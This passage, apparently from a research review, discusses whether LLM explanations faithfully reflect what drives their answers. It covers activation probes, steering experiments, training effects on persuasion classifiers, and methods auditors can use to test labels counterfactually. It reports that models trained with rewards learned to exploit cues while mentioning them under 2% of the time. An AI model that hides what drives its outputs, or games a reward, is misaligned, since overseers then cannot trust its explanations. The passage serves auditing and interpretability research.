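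But even when a probe can predict a model's final answer, the model would not always give that answer directly. On anachronisms, the probe predicted Qwen2.5-7B's final answers with a ROC-AUC of 1.000, yet explaining first raised the model's accuracy from 75.2% to 87.0%. Unless many of its direct answers were unreadable, explaining must have changed at least a tenth of its answers. The activations apparently held enough information to predict the final answer, but the model did not fully use it when answering directly. The probe may have detected evidence for the answer rather than a decision.

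Cox and colleagues also tested whether the direction found by the probe could change answers, by pushing the model's activations towards "yes" or "no". This changed more answers than an equally strong push in an unrelated direction, and the model sometimes invented facts to fit the new answer. In one case, it wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. The experiment shows that the direction can influence the answer, but not that the answer was fixed in advance, because the researchers kept pushing throughout the explanation and the answer. In a reasoning model, neither kind of push changed many answers.

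Another problem with probing partway through an explanation is that the probe may detect the word the model is about to write rather than its final answer. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, studied this using puzzles with several candidate answers. They trained one probe to predict the next candidate the model would name and another to predict its final answer, then applied both just before the model named a wrong candidate. In Qwen3.5-4B, the next-candidate probe was right 96.6% of the time and the final-answer probe 22.1%, where guessing would give 18.6%.

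They then replaced the model's activations at that point with activations from just before it named a different candidate. The model named that different candidate next in 70% of cases, but its final answer changed in only 0.5%, compared with 0.3% without the replacement. A candidate that a probe can read clearly may therefore have little effect on the final answer.

The pattern reversed when Qwen3-8B reasoned about exam questions. A probe could read the final answer more easily than the next option, and could often predict that answer before the model had mentioned any option. Han and colleagues changed the model, the task and the type of probe between the two settings, so the cause of the reversal is unknown. A failed probe does not show that a model is undecided, because the information may be present in a form the probe cannot detect.

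### Whether training for accuracy makes explanations more faithful

A model trained only to give correct labels may give explanations that don't support its labels. In *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained four vision-language models to judge whether an image is persuasive for a given message. When they prompted models trained only on labels to explain before labelling, balanced accuracy fell by 5.5 to 9.4 points. In one of these models, the explanation and the label agreed only 81.2% of the time.

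Before training, the models also tended to call an image persuasive whenever it contained something related to the message. One treated a coffee machine as sufficient evidence for the message "Make coffee at home", although people had found the image unpersuasive. GRPO with a reward for correct labels made this tendency worse. After GRPO with explanations, one model labelled 94.2% of the persuasive images correctly, but only 52.7% of the images it called persuasive were.

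Fine-tuning on explanations from larger models worked better. Balanced accuracy was between 72.5% and 75.7%, about the same as or better than with training on labels alone. The explanations also matched the images and the labels more closely. But the researchers found a trade-off with a third measure, which tests whether the model's decision responds when they edit the visual evidence named in its explanation. Better predictions and more consistent explanations did not reliably come with a better score on this measure, which is the closest of the three to faithfulness.

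ExPO-HM's training lowered conditional decision entropy (CDE), which shows that the model became more decisive. But CDE is low both when the explanation determines the label and when the model was certain before it wrote anything. Sampling several explanations of the same meme could help separate these cases. If the model is nearly certain of "hateful" after some explanations and of "benign" after others, the label depends on which explanation it wrote. If it gives the same label every time, it may have been certain from the start, or its explanations may all have made the same argument.

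Reinforcement learning has had mixed effects on how often models mention cues. The large gap between DeepSeek-R1 and the non-reasoning DeepSeek model suggests that training to reason can help. But Chua and Evans found evidence that reward models, which score outputs during training, make explanations less faithful. According to Young's summary, Chen and colleagues found that rewarding correct answers brought only modest improvements, which then levelled off. When models learned during training to exploit a cue for reward, they mentioned it less than 2% of the time. Among Young's 12 models, training method and model family predicted the mention rate better than size did.

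Developers could instead train for faithfulness directly. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) suggests using the model's behaviour on altered inputs as the objective, which would reward explanations that correctly predict that behaviour. If the model's explanation is that the comparison with dogs was decisive, the experimenter replaces the dogs with a neutral picture and checks whether the label changes. A classifier that relied on the watermark would fail this test, because its label would stay "hateful" without the dogs.

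### What an auditor can infer

An auditor can treat an explanation as a set of claims to check. If it quotes a word that is not in the post or applies a rule that is not in the policy, the stated justification is flawed, regardless of what caused the label. If it contradicts the label, at least one of them is wrong. If it mentions a forbidden factor, such as the author's nationality, the auditor has good reason to investigate, but not proof that the factor changed the label.

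The absence of such a mention is much weaker evidence. Suppose the author's username changes the label on 200 of 1,000 posts, and the explanation never mentions the username unless it changed the label.

| How often the model mentions the influence | Explanations that do not mention it | Labels influenced among those |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 950 | 150 (16%) |
| 90% | 820 | 20 (2.4%) |

At the rate that Chen and colleagues measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a clean explanation lowers the chance that the username influenced the label only from 20% to 16%. At about the rate of Young's best model, the chance falls to 2.4%. But an auditor cannot assume that a rate measured with one kind of cue applies to another. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

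Testing the suspected factor directly is more reliable than relying on the explanation. The auditor can run 1,000 posts twice to measure random variation, then change only the usernames and count how many labels change. This test needs no explanation, so it also works for direct labelling. Explanations can still suggest which factors to test.

Changing one factor at a time can miss influences that overlap. *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs* (2025) notes that a toxic post may contain several reasons for its label, each sufficient on its own. If a post contains both a slur and a threat, removing either one may leave the label unchanged, and then an explanation that names both would wrongly look unfaithful. The auditor has to remove each reason separately and then both together.
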